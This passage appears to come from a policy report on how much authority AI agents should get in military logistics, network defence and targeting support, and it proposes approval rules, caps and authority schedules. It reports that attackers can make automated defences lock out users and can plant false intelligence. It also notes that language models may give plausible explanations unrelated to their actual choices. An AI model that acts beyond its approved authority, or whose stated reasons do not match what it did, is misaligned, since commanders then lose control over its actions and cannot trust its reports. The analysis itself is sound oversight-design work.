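B is the best route if an attack is as bad as 50 lost hours, and A is the best if it is as bad as 20, even though the roads and the enemy are the same. B takes an hour longer than A and lowers the chance of attack by 3 percentage points. If many convoys took B instead of A, they would spend 1 ÷ 0.03, or about 33, extra hours on the road for each attack they avoided. B is therefore better than A if an attack is worse than 33 lost hours. By the same reasoning, C is better than B only if an attack is worse than 200 lost hours.

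A commander must judge whether avoiding an attack is worth 33 hours, because no threat report can settle that. The commander might accept more danger to the crews if the fuel runs a field hospital's generators than if it tops up a reserve tank. The order that sets the agent's task should therefore state how much weight to give delay against danger, so that other officers can see it and object. If a developer builds that weight into the model, the developer makes part of the commander's decision, and the commander may never find out.

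The formula also treats every hour of delay alike, so the agent should first rule out any route that would miss the deadline.

The ranking also depends on the attack estimates. With the weight at 50 hours, A overtakes B if A's real chance of attack is below 3%, rather than the estimated 4%. I doubt any threat report is precise enough to distinguish 3% from 4%. The agent should show this break-even point next to the ranking so the officer knows which estimate to question.

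A fixed formula also makes convoys predictable. In *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries*, Lawrence (2026) reports that Gen. Randall Reed, head of US Transportation Command, called predictable supply chains a "self-induced vulnerability" and said that AI could help randomize routes. If every convoy takes B, the enemy will learn to wait there. Once the chance of attack on B exceeds 2%, A is the better choice at the 50-hour weight. A commander could instead approve several routes with similar scores and let the agent pick one at random for each draft.

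Reed also warned that adversaries may manipulate algorithms and lead logisticians into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence". In the convoy example, false reports of mines on routes A and C might be enough to put the trucks on B.

### Resupplying artillery

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's case study covers a larger version of the same problem, which is keeping US Army artillery supplied with ammunition. The Maven Smart System has sped up targeting so much that guns could run out of ammunition unless resupply speeds up as well. The present process has four steps:

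1. Planners forecast how much ammunition the units will need, given the planned targets, the pace of operations and the enemy situation.
2. Each unit reports what it has, what it has used and what it expects to need over the next 72 hours. These reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate.
3. Staff check the reports by hand, find out what is available along the supply chain and write the ammunition order.
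4. Staff plan the deliveries with the supply points, the transport units, the receiving units and the commanders whose areas the trucks will cross.

Staff do much of this work by voice, email and chat, with the numbers in spreadsheets and slides. Maven already contains the targets that the forecast is based on. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose adding live ammunition counts, depot stocks, available trucks and a map of usable roads. Maven could then continuously update a draft order and produce a delivery plan in minutes. Staff could use the time saved to resupply units sooner or to review the plan more carefully.

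The draft resupply order is described as "ready for review and transmission whenever the appropriate commander decides". This could mean that the agent only prepares the order, or that it also sends the order once the commander approves. Maven already passes fire orders to artillery units once a human approves, so resupply would probably work the same way. Because the draft is constantly updated, it could change after the commander reads it but before she approves it, so the software should freeze the version under review.

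Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider data a bigger obstacle than software. The information exists, but individual transport companies, depots and artillery units keep it in their own files and often regard it as a local administrative matter. Some owners are reluctant to share it because they worry that others will misunderstand it or find errors.

*From Reactive to Proactive* (Payne and Tan, 2026) describes exercises in which the XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that pioneered the use of Maven, tried to take live ammunition counts from the system that controls artillery fire. In May 2025, the link to Maven was unstable because the artillery terminal's network address kept changing. In August, it stayed stable for all of a five-day exercise, as did links to two other companies' products. One of those products, TyrOS from Rune Technologies, used the counts to generate resupply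 options.

The counts still depended on soldiers at the gun typing in the type and number of rounds, so the corps still needed the traditional status reports. Its forecasts also assumed that each unit fires its full allowance every day and that every planned resupply mission succeeds. The second assumption sets the chance of losing a convoy to zero on every route. An agent that relied on such a forecast would probably overestimate units' stocks.

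Better data would not remove all the risks. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Officers may also stop cross-checking figures because they assume the system has done so. Leaders may cut the staff and time for decisions, which would leave the unit less able to cope when the system fails. The time saved on planning will therefore lead to better review only if someone sets it aside for that purpose.

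It is also uncertain how much time the proposed resupply system would save, since it doesn't exist yet. The report's main comparison, in which 20 people did work that once took 2,000, comes from targeting. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point to UPS, FedEx and Amazon as proof that software can schedule deliveries at huge scale, but they acknowledge that UPS doesn't deliver off-road or in contested areas, the conditions that make the convoy decision hard.

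### Logistics agents in use

Other US logistics organizations are already using agents or testing similar tools. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and manages supplies for the US armed forces, handles $55–60 billion of supply-chain activity a year and roughly 13 billion transactions, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). If the transaction count is also annual, it averages about 400 per second, too many for people to approve one by one.

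The Defense Logistics Agency's use of AI has grown quickly. In March 2025, the agency had over 55 AI models in production, testing or use (ExecutiveGov, *DLA Troop Support Teams Pitch AI, Digital Workforce Concepts*). A year later, its chief information officer, Adarryl Roberts, was still exploring the idea of a "digital employee" (Collins, 2026, *DLA's Adarryl Roberts Discusses AI/ML in Agency's Digital Transformation*). By September 2026, nearly 200 agentic bots were running autonomously (Konkel, 2026, *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency*).

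As with the 60,000 agents on GenAI.mil, we can infer little from the number of bots about what they are allowed to do. The quality of the agency's planning also matters. DVIDS's *DLA Troop Support begins journey to predictive data with AI integration* (2026) reports a goal of 85% "planned support accuracy" by September 2026, which presumably measures how well the agency's plans match what the services need. Even if the agency met that goal, an agent that automatically reordered stock from those plans would repeat their remaining errors.

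*Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (Hlad, 2026) reports that the US Marines are testing a "logistics decision engine" for a whole theatre. Decisions at that level could affect many units at once, so such a tool needs tighter limits than one that restocks a single storeroom.

Trumpler and colleagues ran the beer distribution game described above 240 times and scored each agent's autonomy from 0 to 1, according to how many of its tasks it created itself and how rarely it consulted a user. On their fitted line, going from 0 to 1 lowered the distributor's costs by about €211 but raised the retailer's by €68. The retailer's fill rate, the share of demand it could meet, also fell by almost 10 percentage points, from an already poor average of 29%.

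The simulated user approved every request, so the experiment didn't test whether a competent reviewer would have helped. Still, a forward supply point resembles the retailer more than the distributor, which is a modest reason to try automatic ordering at rear depots first.

### Which actions can run automatically

An agent can query stock on the military's own networks without approval. It can also place low-value reorders without approval under a spending cap, because a mistaken order for air filters affects one storeroom and can usually be cancelled or returned. Commercial firms already give agents more authority than this. Trumpler and colleagues mention Pactum AI, whose agents automate many of the smaller supplier negotiations for companies such as Walmart.

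The spending cap should apply to the running total as well as to each order. Otherwise, an agent with a limit of $1,000 per order could spend $50,000 in 50 orders. Parts with long delivery times should need approval at any price, because price is a poor guide to importance. Roberts says some weapon parts take two to five years to procure and deliver, so a mistaken order for a cheap part might not be noticed until the wrong part arrives.

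An agent should not divert scarce ammunition automatically, because giving it to one unit takes it from another, and the same transfer can be harmless one day and disastrous the next. It also should not automatically change priorities between units, because those depend on what the commander is trying to achieve. In an example from Wood and colleagues, a commander in a war of attrition may choose to do only basic repairs on vehicles that will probably be lost soon, and an algorithm trained on past maintenance may not adapt to that choice.

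The authority schedule for the convoy agent might look like this, with invented limits and without the columns for basis and expiry date:

| Action and objects | Authority level | Conditions | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up stocks, roads and threats on military networks | Read | Only for the theatre that the agent supports | None |
| Send an outside service a query that depends on the convoy | Act after approval | The officer sees the exact query first. No answer counts as a refusal. | Supply officer |
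| Rank routes | Recommend | The agent uses the commander's weight and deadline, and shows the break-even points | None; the supply officer chooses the route |
| Draft a movement order | Prepare | The draft reserves nothing, and only the supply officer can open it | None |
| Send a movement order | Withheld | The supply officer sends it from her own account | Not applicable |
| Reorder routine stores | Act and report | At most $1,000 per order and $5,000 per week. No part that takes over 90 days to arrive. | None |
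| Divert ammunition or change priorities between units | Recommend | The agent names the unit that would lose out | None; the commander over both units decides |

### When links fail or time is short

The strongest argument for letting an agent send orders comes from emergencies. Suppose the convoy is already on route A when a missile destroys a bridge ahead of it. The agent learns of this within seconds, but the supply officer is out of contact. Such communication failures are likely in a major war. Shannon Judd of Amazon Web Services told a panel that the designers of systems built 30 years ago assumed network connections, reliable GPS and safe local logistics, conditions that no longer hold (DefenseScoop, 2026).

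The approval rule from the previous section partly supports this argument. Suppose a wrong order wastes 50 hours, the officer catches 80% of wrong orders, and each review takes her five minutes. If waiting for her wastes another five minutes, approval is worthwhile when the agent is wrong more than about 0.4% of the time. If waiting wastes two hours, the threshold rises to about 5%. An agent that is wrong 2% of the time should therefore wait for approval in the first case and send the order without it in the second.

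However, that 2% would come from tests with working links. The agent's own information travels over the same networks, so it may know less than usual just when it is acting alone. The Strategist notes that AI-enabled logistics depends on uninterrupted data flows and that intruders can corrupt scheduling data. If losing contact with the officer switches the agent to automatic sending, an enemy who can jam the link can trigger that switch, and might also plant the report of a destroyed bridge.

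Planning ahead can provide most of the speed without this weakness. Before the convoy leaves, the commander can approve route A and name B as the alternative if the bridge is down. The convoy commander carries both routes and can switch without contacting anyone once she has seen that the bridge is down. The agent could also have "act and report" authority to send the convoy hazard warnings. A false warning would delay the convoy a little, but a person on the spot would still decide how to respond.

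This works less well for cargo drones and uncrewed trucks, which have no convoy commander. They can carry approved alternatives too, but if none fits the situation, the vehicle has to stop or turn back, and the base may go without fuel. A commander who can't accept that might reasonably let the software choose a new route for an uncrewed truck, since no driver is at risk.

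## Cyber defence: quarantining a workstation and isolating a network

A network-defence agent often has less time to act than the officer who sends the fuel convoy, who can usually take a few minutes to decide. An intruder may reach a second computer while an analyst is still reading the alarm about the first. The agent can respond by quarantining the first computer or by isolating the whole segment or site. It can quarantine an ordinary office workstation automatically, but it should wait for a person's approval before isolating a large network, even though the intruder is just as fast in both cases.

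### What a quarantine cuts

Microsoft Defender, which monitors office computers for intruders, offers a commercial version of this action. In May 2026, Microsoft released a preview that can automatically disconnect a device when the software is highly confident that an attacker is using the device as a foothold.

Microsoft gives a timeline of one such quarantine at QNET, a direct-selling company. A user had opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows program to fetch more code from the attacker's server. Two detectors raised alarms at 09:23:20. The software took 102 seconds to compare the alarms with other signals and choose a response, 14 seconds to start the quarantine and 12 seconds to complete it, or 128 seconds in all.

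A quarantined computer can't reach the internet or other computers on its own network. It stays connected to the Microsoft Defender service, so analysts can still investigate and release it. Administrators can also keep email and chat working to tell the user what is happening. The computer's files and running programs stay in place. Robert Enderle, a consultant quoted in CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), says the old habit of pulling the power plug destroyed evidence in memory.

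An analyst undoes a quarantine by clicking a release button. According to a guide from Attic Security, the connection returns within a few minutes, and a quarantine that a person ordered lasts until a person ends it. An automatic quarantine has a time limit, which keeps a forgotten user from being cut off indefinitely but could also reconnect an infected computer that nobody has examined. The agent should therefore alert an analyst before the limit runs out.

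Releasing a computer from quarantine sometimes fails. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* warns that computers that use a web proxy, an intermediary for internet traffic, may not recover. Quarantined computers that send all their traffic through a virtual private network lose contact with the Defender service. A script can release an unresponsive computer, but it works on only one named machine and expires after three days. A deployed headquarters that relies on a virtual private network should test the release before it lets an agent quarantine anything.

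Quarantining a server that hosts virtual machines also disconnects all of those machines. Microsoft's automatic quarantine currently covers only workstations, which is a sensible limit for a military agent as well.

### What isolation cuts

The agent or an engineer isolates a network by rewriting firewall rules or switching off router ports so that no traffic crosses the network's boundary. The trigger for isolation should be evidence that quarantines are failing to contain the intruder, such as a stolen administrator's account or malware that encrypts files faster than the agent can disconnect machines.

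People inside the isolated segment can still print and open files on local servers. They lose outside email, shared databases and usually internet telephony. They may also be unable to log in if the server that checks their passwords is at another site. The intruder loses remote control, but malware already inside can keep spreading between machines. Isolation therefore protects the rest of the network more than the isolated segment.

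Restoring the old firewall rules takes seconds if someone can still reach the firewall, but reconnecting safely takes much longer because staff first have to check the machines for leftover malware, and the databases on the two sides then have to synchronise. This could take days for a large site.

The agent may also cut off its own access to the network it isolates. If it runs at headquarters and isolates a distant base, it can no longer monitor the base or reverse the isolation. The firewall needs a separate management link that stays open during isolation, and engineers should test that link regularly.

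### How fast intruders move

In 2025, criminals took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they entered to another one, according to the security company CrowdStrike (2026). That was 65% faster than in 2024, and the fastest took 27 seconds. The QNET quarantine took 128 seconds, which is less than the average but more than the fastest. However, those 128 seconds are counted from the first alarm, and on Microsoft's timeline the user may have opened the malicious file up to 53 minutes earlier.

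A routine malware alarm may also be followed by a ransomware attack before an analyst gets to it, because some criminals break in and then hand over their access to a second group, which may install ransomware. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which draws on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports that the median time before such a hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Hand-offs occurred in only 9% of the investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

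AI may shorten these times further. SANS, a cybersecurity training institute, estimates that AI attackers gain privileges and move between machines about 47 times as fast as people. At that rate, 29 minutes would become 37 seconds. The estimate combines research from several organizations, including CrowdStrike, so it is not independent of the figures above. SANS also describes an attack in which an AI agent issued about 20,000 commands, but four days passed between the first reconnaissance and the full attack.

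Spies often move much more slowly. In Mandiant's investigations, intruders had been inside for a median of 14 days before anyone noticed, and for a median of 122 days in espionage cases. Waiting five more minutes for approval hardly matters when a spy has been there for four months. An immediate quarantine might even do harm by alerting the spy before an analyst has had an hour to find the other computers the spy controls. An agent could therefore quarantine a workstation automatically when it sees signs of ransomware, but ask for approval first when it suspects espionage.

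### The approval rule in staff hours

Under the approval rule, a person should review an action if p × r × H > (1 − p) × L + c. The table applies the rule to both actions. All the values are illustrative, and all except p and r are in staff hours.

| | Quarantine one workstation | Isolate a site |
|---|---|---|
| p: chance that the agent's proposal is wrong | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| r: share of wrong proposals that the reviewer catches | 0.9 | 0.9 |
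| H: harm if a wrong action goes ahead | 4 | 40,000 |
| L: loss from delaying a right action | 200 | 200 |
| c: burden of one review | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Harm that review prevents: p × r × H | 0.18 | 1,800 |
| Price of review: (1 − p) × L + c | 190.25 | 190.25 |
| **Result** | **Automate** | **Require approval** |

One person loses half a day when a workstation is wrongly quarantined, while 5,000 people lose eight hours each when a network is wrongly isolated. Delay lets the intruder reach more computers, and the loss is the extra work of cleaning them up. Only H differs between the two columns, and that difference is enough to reverse the decision.

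The next table shows how far each value would have to move, with the others unchanged, to reverse each result.

| Value | Quarantine needs approval if | Isolation can be automatic if |
|---|---|---|
| p | Above 98% | Below about 0.55% |
| r | Never | Below about 9.5% |
| H | Above about 4,228 hours | Below about 4,228 hours |
| L | Never | Above about 1,894 hours |

Automatic quarantine is justified regardless of how fast intruders move. Even if delay did no harm, a review would use 0.25 hours of an analyst's time to prevent 0.18 hours of harm. The error rate hardly matters either, so the agent can act on fairly weak alarms. However, weak alarms interrupt more people, and each alarm makes it more likely that the agent will disconnect a machine that somebody badly needs.

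Whether approval is worthwhile for isolation depends much more on the figures. Microsoft says it keeps the threshold for automatic quarantine at 99% precision, which means that 99 of every 100 devices it disconnects are compromised. This is the company's own claim, and it is about single workstations. But even if an agent proposed isolation with the same accuracy, so that p = 0.01, review would prevent 360 hours of harm and lose about 198 hours. The error rate would have to fall by almost half from there before approval stopped being worthwhile.

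Whether the gate is worthwhile also depends on how quickly the reviewer responds. If L is 200 hours because approval takes five minutes, the intruder causes 40 hours of loss for every minute of waiting. At that constant rate, the gate remains worthwhile until the wait reaches about 47 minutes. Ransomware that destroys a thousand computers could push the loss past the break-even point of 1,894 hours much sooner. A commander who fears this should first make sure that someone can answer within five minutes, day or night, because that is a far smaller burden than a mistaken isolation. The officer also has to understand what she is approving. An officer who wakes at 3 a.m. and accepts whatever is on the screen may well catch fewer than 9.5% of the errors.

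### Machines that need different treatment

The estimate of four lost hours is wrong for some workstations, such as one that controls an air-defence launcher, runs patient monitors in a military hospital, or carries a commander's only link to her units. If the agent wrongly disconnects one of these, people may die. As with unlawful strikes, no number of saved staff hours should outweigh that.

Leaving the intruder in place can also kill people, so these workstations can't go on a list of machines the agent ignores. The agent should have "act after approval" authority for them, and the approver should be whoever knows what the machine is doing at that moment. For example, the officer in charge of the launcher knows whether aircraft are approaching and whether the crew can switch to a backup console. The unit should arrange that backup long before the agent proposes a quarantine.

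A quarantine can also be partial. When an attacker compromises a critical server, such as a domain controller (which checks everyone's logins), Microsoft's software can block only certain ports and directions of traffic. The server keeps working, but the attacker loses the easiest ways to spread. A similar partial block might suit a hospital workstation if technicians have tested which connections the medical equipment needs.

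Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against exempting devices, because exemptions weaken protection against serious attacks. The advice has some force, since an intruder who obtains the list of exempt machines knows where to hide. The list should therefore be short and secret, and each entry should expire. But Microsoft writes mainly for businesses, where a wrong quarantine rarely endangers anyone.

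Whoever sets the exemptions also has to check what the software's settings do. Administrators can choose an automation level for each group of devices. According to Microsoft, the level called "Semi" still lets the software contain an attack without manual approval. The name could mislead an administrator who wants to approve any containment of devices on a hospital ward.

### Many quarantines can amount to isolation

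Ten thousand mistaken quarantines at four hours each waste 40,000 hours, as much as the mistaken isolation in the table. An agent that is allowed to quarantine any number of workstations can therefore isolate a site one machine at a time, without using the action that needs approval.

Applying the approval rule to each machine separately hides this problem, because it assumes that every machine adds the same H and L. Ten thousand quarantines then look as favourable as one. But H grows faster than the number of machines. If two of an operations centre's forty workstations go down, staff at the others can cover the work, but if all forty go down, the centre stops working.

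The error rate changes as well. Five hundred alarms in ten minutes could result from a disastrous attack or from a software update that made the detector malfunction. If the update is the cause, nearly all the alarms are wrong for the same reason. The 5% error rate from ordinary days does not show which has happened.

An hourly cap on quarantines makes the agent stop and ask a person before quarantining more workstations. With a cap of 20, a faulty detector can waste only 80 staff hours in the first hour, and by then a person should be looking into the problem. Because 20 an hour still adds up to 480 a day, the schedule should also limit how many of a unit's workstations can be in quarantine at once, to perhaps 10%. All copies of the agent and its sub-agents have to share one count, or ten sub-agents could quarantine 200 workstations an hour.

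A related Microsoft function contains a suspect device by making other computers refuse to communicate with it. Microsoft recommends containing at most 100 devices at a time. That limit is meant to prevent performance problems, so it shouldn't serve as a safety cap. A suitable cap depends on how many workstations the unit can lose and still do its job.

An intruder who knows the cap could set off 20 alarms on unimportant machines and then attack the twenty-first. When the agent reaches the cap, it should call the watch officer immediately and keep proposing quarantines, which she can approve one at a time or as a group. She could also raise the cap for the rest of that incident.

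### Attackers who set off the defences

*Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) describes how attackers can imitate a serious intrusion so that the automated response locks out legitimate users. In a test network with 18 user accounts, Enriquez simulated attacker activity on several of them until Microsoft's software detected an attack with high confidence. CSO Online reports that the software then disabled all 18 accounts, including the local administrator's, and nobody could get into the domain.

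This was a small laboratory test by a SANS Institute student, and it involved accounts rather than computers. It doesn't show how often the trick would work in a large organization whose administrators have configured the software carefully. Microsoft, which declined to comment on the paper, recommends leaving the automatic response on and making targeted exclusions, because even a few extra minutes can let an attacker do significant damage.

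The test does show a limit of precision figures. In an attack like this, the alarms may be correct because an intruder really is on the network, but the agent responds in the wrong way. A detector that is right 99% of the time can still fail to prevent that mistake, so testers should separately measure how often the agent's action was a good idea.

Enriquez also describes a real incident from the spring of 2025. A user entered a password on a fraudulent website, and Defender disabled the account and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts didn't realize their own software had done this, so they thought an intruder was spreading through the network and called in the security leadership. If an agent had asked them then to approve an isolation, they might well have agreed. Every automatic action should therefore appear on the analysts' screens with the agent's name and the alarm that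 triggered it.

Disabling accounts needs its own row in the authority schedule. Johannes Ullrich, the SANS Institute's dean of research, warns that attackers can delay the response by getting the software to disrupt administrators' accounts. The agent should have no control over at least two emergency administrator accounts, and their passwords should be kept on paper in a safe.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

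The best-known example of a single action with very large reach is the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent to customers on July 19, 2024. No AI agent or attacker was involved. The update was a small data file meant to help CrowdStrike's software recognize new attack techniques, and it contained an error that the company's automated checks had missed. Windows computers that loaded the file crashed, restarted and crashed again. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers were affected. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed procedures.

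CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this did not repair the computers that the file had already disabled. Many had crashed before they could download a correction, so technicians had to start them by hand and delete the file, which took days in some organizations. An agent that isolates a base could create the same problem if it cuts the link that engineers would use to reconnect the base.

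Human approval would probably not have prevented the CrowdStrike outage. The faulty file looked much like earlier ones, so r was close to zero, and when r is zero, review prevents no harm however large H is. Sending the file to a few thousand computers first and waiting would have been more useful, and CrowdStrike introduced staged releases afterwards. Similarly, a network-defence agent with a new firewall rule for forty sites should apply it at one small site and check that people there can still work before anyone approves the other thirty-nine.

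### Who may isolate a network

Approval to isolate a base's network could come from the duty officer at the network operations centre, with the agreement of the commander whose operations depend on the connection. A security analyst may recommend isolation but, unlike the people who use the network, usually can't tell what it would interrupt, such as a medical evacuation being coordinated over that link.

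The schedule should name a deputy for each of them, and the agent should contact them by a phone or radio that doesn't use the network in question. An intruder who controls the email server could forge an approval sent by email.

If nobody answers, the agent must not isolate the site, or an attacker could trigger the isolation by jamming the officer's phone. The agent still has plenty to do in the meantime:

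- call the deputies in a fixed order and keep trying
- continue quarantining workstations up to the cap
- block traffic to the attacker's known addresses at the site's own firewall
- apply the partial blocks that technicians have already tested on critical servers
- save the logs, and prepare the firewall change so that the officer has only one decision to make

These steps may not be enough, because ransomware could destroy much of a site while the agent waits. A commander who finds that risk unacceptable can approve isolation in advance for named segments and triggers. This is reasonable for small or unimportant segments. On the illustrative figures, waiting for approval during an incident is worthwhile only if a mistaken isolation would lose more than 4,228 working hours, equivalent to about 530 people losing an eight-hour day. A training network with 100 users falls well below that threshold.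 By approving isolation in advance, the commander still makes the decision herself, has time to consider what depends on the segment, and can set a date on which her approval ends.

A schedule for the agent might contain these rows, again with invented limits and without the columns for basis and expiry date:

| Action and objects | Authority level | Conditions | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine an office workstation | Act and report | Two detectors agree. At most 20 an hour, and at most 10% of a unit's workstations at once. The agent alerts an analyst before the time limit ends. | None |
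| Quarantine more workstations than the cap allows | Act after approval | The agent shows what the alarms have in common | Security watch officer |
| Quarantine a workstation on the weapon, medical or command list | Act after approval | A backup is ready. No answer counts as a refusal. | Officer in charge of that function |
| Apply a partial block to a critical server | Act and report | Only blocks that technicians have tested on that server | None |
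| Disable an emergency administrator account | Withheld | None | Not applicable |
| Isolate the training network | Act and report | Malware is encrypting files on at least three machines | None; the commander has approved it in advance |
| Isolate any other segment or the whole site | Act after approval | The separate management link works. No answer counts as a refusal. | Network duty officer, with the agreement of the commander who depends on the link |

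A workstation that appears in no list or inventory should count as critical until someone finds out what it does.

### Experiments with autonomous defenders

Most published experiments take place in simulations. The best known are the CAGE Challenges, competitions run by the Technical Cooperation Program, through which Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States share defence research. Competitors submit software that must remove attackers from a simulated network called CybORG, protect its critical services and keep it available to users. Earlier entries used reinforcement learning, in which software runs the simulation many times and learns from its score.

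*Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) extended the second challenge with random networks of three or four segments, each with two to five computers. It compared three trained defenders with two simple rule-based ones and counted how often the attacker succeeded in harming the network per game, averaged over 100 games:

| Defender | Harmful attacks per game |
|---|---|
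| Blue-RD: trained, with restricted choices and preventive measures | 2 |
| Blue-R: trained, with restricted choices | 29 |
| PPO: trained, with free choice of actions | 99 |
| Restore: rule-based | 837 |
| Monitor: rule-based | 964 |

Training clearly helped in this simulation. The two best defenders could choose only actions that suited the current signs of intrusion, and they learned faster than the unrestricted defender. The restriction was a training aid, not a safety measure, but the result is mild evidence that limiting an agent's actions need not weaken the defence.

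The counts don't include false alarms. A defender that constantly disconnected healthy computers could keep attackers out and still be useless to the people on the network. The CAGE Challenges do give credit for availability, but they combine the harm from attackers and the harm from the defender into a single score, so two defenders could get the same score even if one interrupts far more users. Someone who sets authority levels needs the two harms measured separately, because p and H come from the interruptions and L comes from the attacks.

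The games also differ from real networks in ways that affect the case for automation. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) trained its defenders in games of 200 steps, in which the attacker and the defender each take one action per step. Because the defender is never slower than the attacker, these games can't measure how much harm a five-minute wait for approval would do. The standard attacker is a script that moves through the network at random and exploits whatever it finds, without studying the defender or trying to provoke it.

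In 2025, *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* brought language models into the fourth challenge, placing them in a team with reinforcement-learning agents. It also proposed ways to analyse the explanations that the language models generated for their actions. These explanations could help an approving officer, who gets none from an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, but they could also mislead her, since a model can generate a plausible explanation that has little to do with its choice.

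The fourth challenge is realistic in that each defender sees only part of the network and can tell the others very little. Under these conditions, if a base has two outside links, each guarded by a different agent, both agents could close their own link and cut off the base without either having decided to isolate it. The shared count needed to enforce the cap on quarantines should therefore include closed links.

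Experiments of this kind can help developers choose between designs, but they can't supply the error rate for an authority schedule, because simulated users and alarms are far simpler than those on a base. *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (Malatji, 2025) suggests matching types of agent to security tasks and increasing their autonomy in three steps, from assisted to fully autonomous. Malatji acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the framework on live networks. A unit will probably learn more by running its own agent at the "recommend" level for a few months and counting how many of the proposed quarantines its analysts would have regretted.

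### Other people's networks

All the actions described so far take place on equipment that the agent's own organization controls. An agent that traces an intruder to an outside server may also be able to break into that server and shut it down. The server may belong to a hospital or a company in a neutral country, and its owner may not know that an attacker is using it. A base commander's authority over her own network doesn't extend to that server, so she can't delegate authority over it to an agent.

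Calling the action defensive doesn't determine which legal rules apply. *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers, Lieber Institute, 2025) describes defensive operations as reactive and offensive ones as taken on an actor's own initiative against a specific target. These terms come from military doctrine, not international law. In an armed conflict, the rules on attacks apply to acts of violence "whether in offence or defence". States disagree about whether an operation that disables a computer without physically damaging it is an attack, and about which rules apply if it isn't. Outside armed conflict, human rights law and other peacetime rules apply.

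A network-defence agent should therefore not be authorized to act on outside systems, even to scan an intruder's server. This restriction does not cover blocking that server's traffic at the base's own firewall, which changes only the base's equipment. A commander who wants to act against the server has to refer the case to an organization with separate legal authority for such operations, and the agent can prepare the evidence.

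Shared networks are harder to classify. A base may host a network segment that a coalition partner owns, or rent its servers from a company. The agent may be technically able to disconnect them, but the partner may be using the segment for its own operations. Before an incident, the two organizations should agree which links either may cut, who must be told and how quickly. Without an agreement, the agent can quarantine its own side's workstations but must not quarantine the partner's.

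## Targeting support: ranking sensor tracks without starting an engagement

An agent that ranks sensor tracks only displays a list, but the list may lead an officer to attack the wrong people. That is a far more serious error than quarantining the wrong laptop, which loses somebody half a day. Limits on the ranking agent have to cover both the tools it can use and how its list influences whoever reads it.

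### From detection to engagement

Armed forces divide up targeting in different ways, but most versions include the nine steps below. Suppose a coastal headquarters watches a busy strait with radars, cameras and drones, and a radar picks up a boat.

| Step | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect | The radar receives an echo from the water | Software |
| 2. Track | Successive echoes become one moving object | Software |
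| 3. Classify | The object gets a label, such as "small fast boat" | Agent |
| 4. Identify | Somebody works out whose boat it is and what it is doing | Agent suggests, analyst decides |
| 5. Rank | The boat gets a place in a list of tracks | **Agent, which stops here** |
| 6. Nominate | Somebody proposes the boat as a target | Analyst |
| 7. Approve | Somebody decides whether to attack it | Officer with authority over the use of force |
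| 8. Assign a weapon | Staff choose what to attack it with, and when | Staff |
| 9. Engage | A crew fires | Crew |

Analysts use ranks to decide which track to look at first, while a nomination is a proposal to attack something. Ranking can turn into nomination without anyone deciding that it should. If software copies every track with a score above 3.5 onto the nomination list, the agent is nominating targets, whatever its authority schedule allows. An analyst should therefore create each nomination herself, from an account the agent can't use, just as the supply officer sends the convoy's movement order.

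The agent also needs no tool for assigning or firing weapons. This matters most on a platform such as Maven, which handles both potential targets and fire orders.

### Scoring three tracks

A simple way to rank tracks is to multiply two numbers:

score = probability that the track is hostile × threat value

The threat value, from 0 to 10, is the harm the object could do if it is hostile. Here are three invented tracks:

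| Track | Probability hostile | Threat value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone over the harbour | 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Fast boat heading for the fuel pier | 0.5 | 8 | **4.0** |
| Aircraft descending towards the headquarters | 0.2 | 10 | 2.0 |

A high rank does not identify a track as hostile. The boat ranks first with a 50% probability of being hostile, ahead of the drone, which is much more likely to be hostile. If officers attacked every track like the boat, about half of their attacks would hit fishermen, police or others with no part in the fighting. The boat would stay first until its probability of being hostile fell below 2.7 ÷ 8, or about 34%, when it would be about twice as likely to be harmless as hostile.

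The formula still makes sense for deciding where to look, because checking a harmless boat takes a minute and missing an armed one could mean losing the pier. It doesn't work for deciding whom to attack, because a high threat value can't make a fishing crew a lawful target. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify what they are attacking, so the identification has to be good enough by itself before anyone weighs the threat. Even certainty that a ship belongs to the enemy may not be enough, since nobody may attack an enemy hospital ship while it keeps to its medical role.

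There is reason to doubt both inputs. The threat values depend partly on a commander's judgement, as the weight for danger does in the convoy example. If a crash into the headquarters rates 25 on a scale where the boat rates 8, the aircraft scores 5.0 and ranks first, but a scale that stops at 10 cannot show this.

The probabilities are meaningful only if about half the tracks that the agent marks 0.5 turn out to be hostile, and in wartime many tracks are never confirmed either way. An enemy can also distort the probabilities, for example by faking signals that make a neutral ship look like a warship. In June 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Department how it was balancing rapid adoption against the risk of manipulation designed to cause friendly fire or civilian harm.

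### How a ranking shapes the decision

Suppose the strait contains 200 tracks and the analysts can examine 20 of them in an hour. By ranking the tracks, the agent in effect decides which 180 nobody will look at. An approval gate doesn't help, because it checks what the agent proposes, not what it leaves out. In the approval rule, r is zero for any track the reviewer doesn't see.

One remedy is to add a few low-ranked tracks to the list at random. If one in 50 of these is hostile, there are probably three or four hostile tracks among the 180. The commander can then decide whether that is tolerable or she needs more analysts. Another remedy is to reserve some places for tracks with a very high threat value, regardless of probability. Otherwise, the aircraft could rank below many small drones all day.

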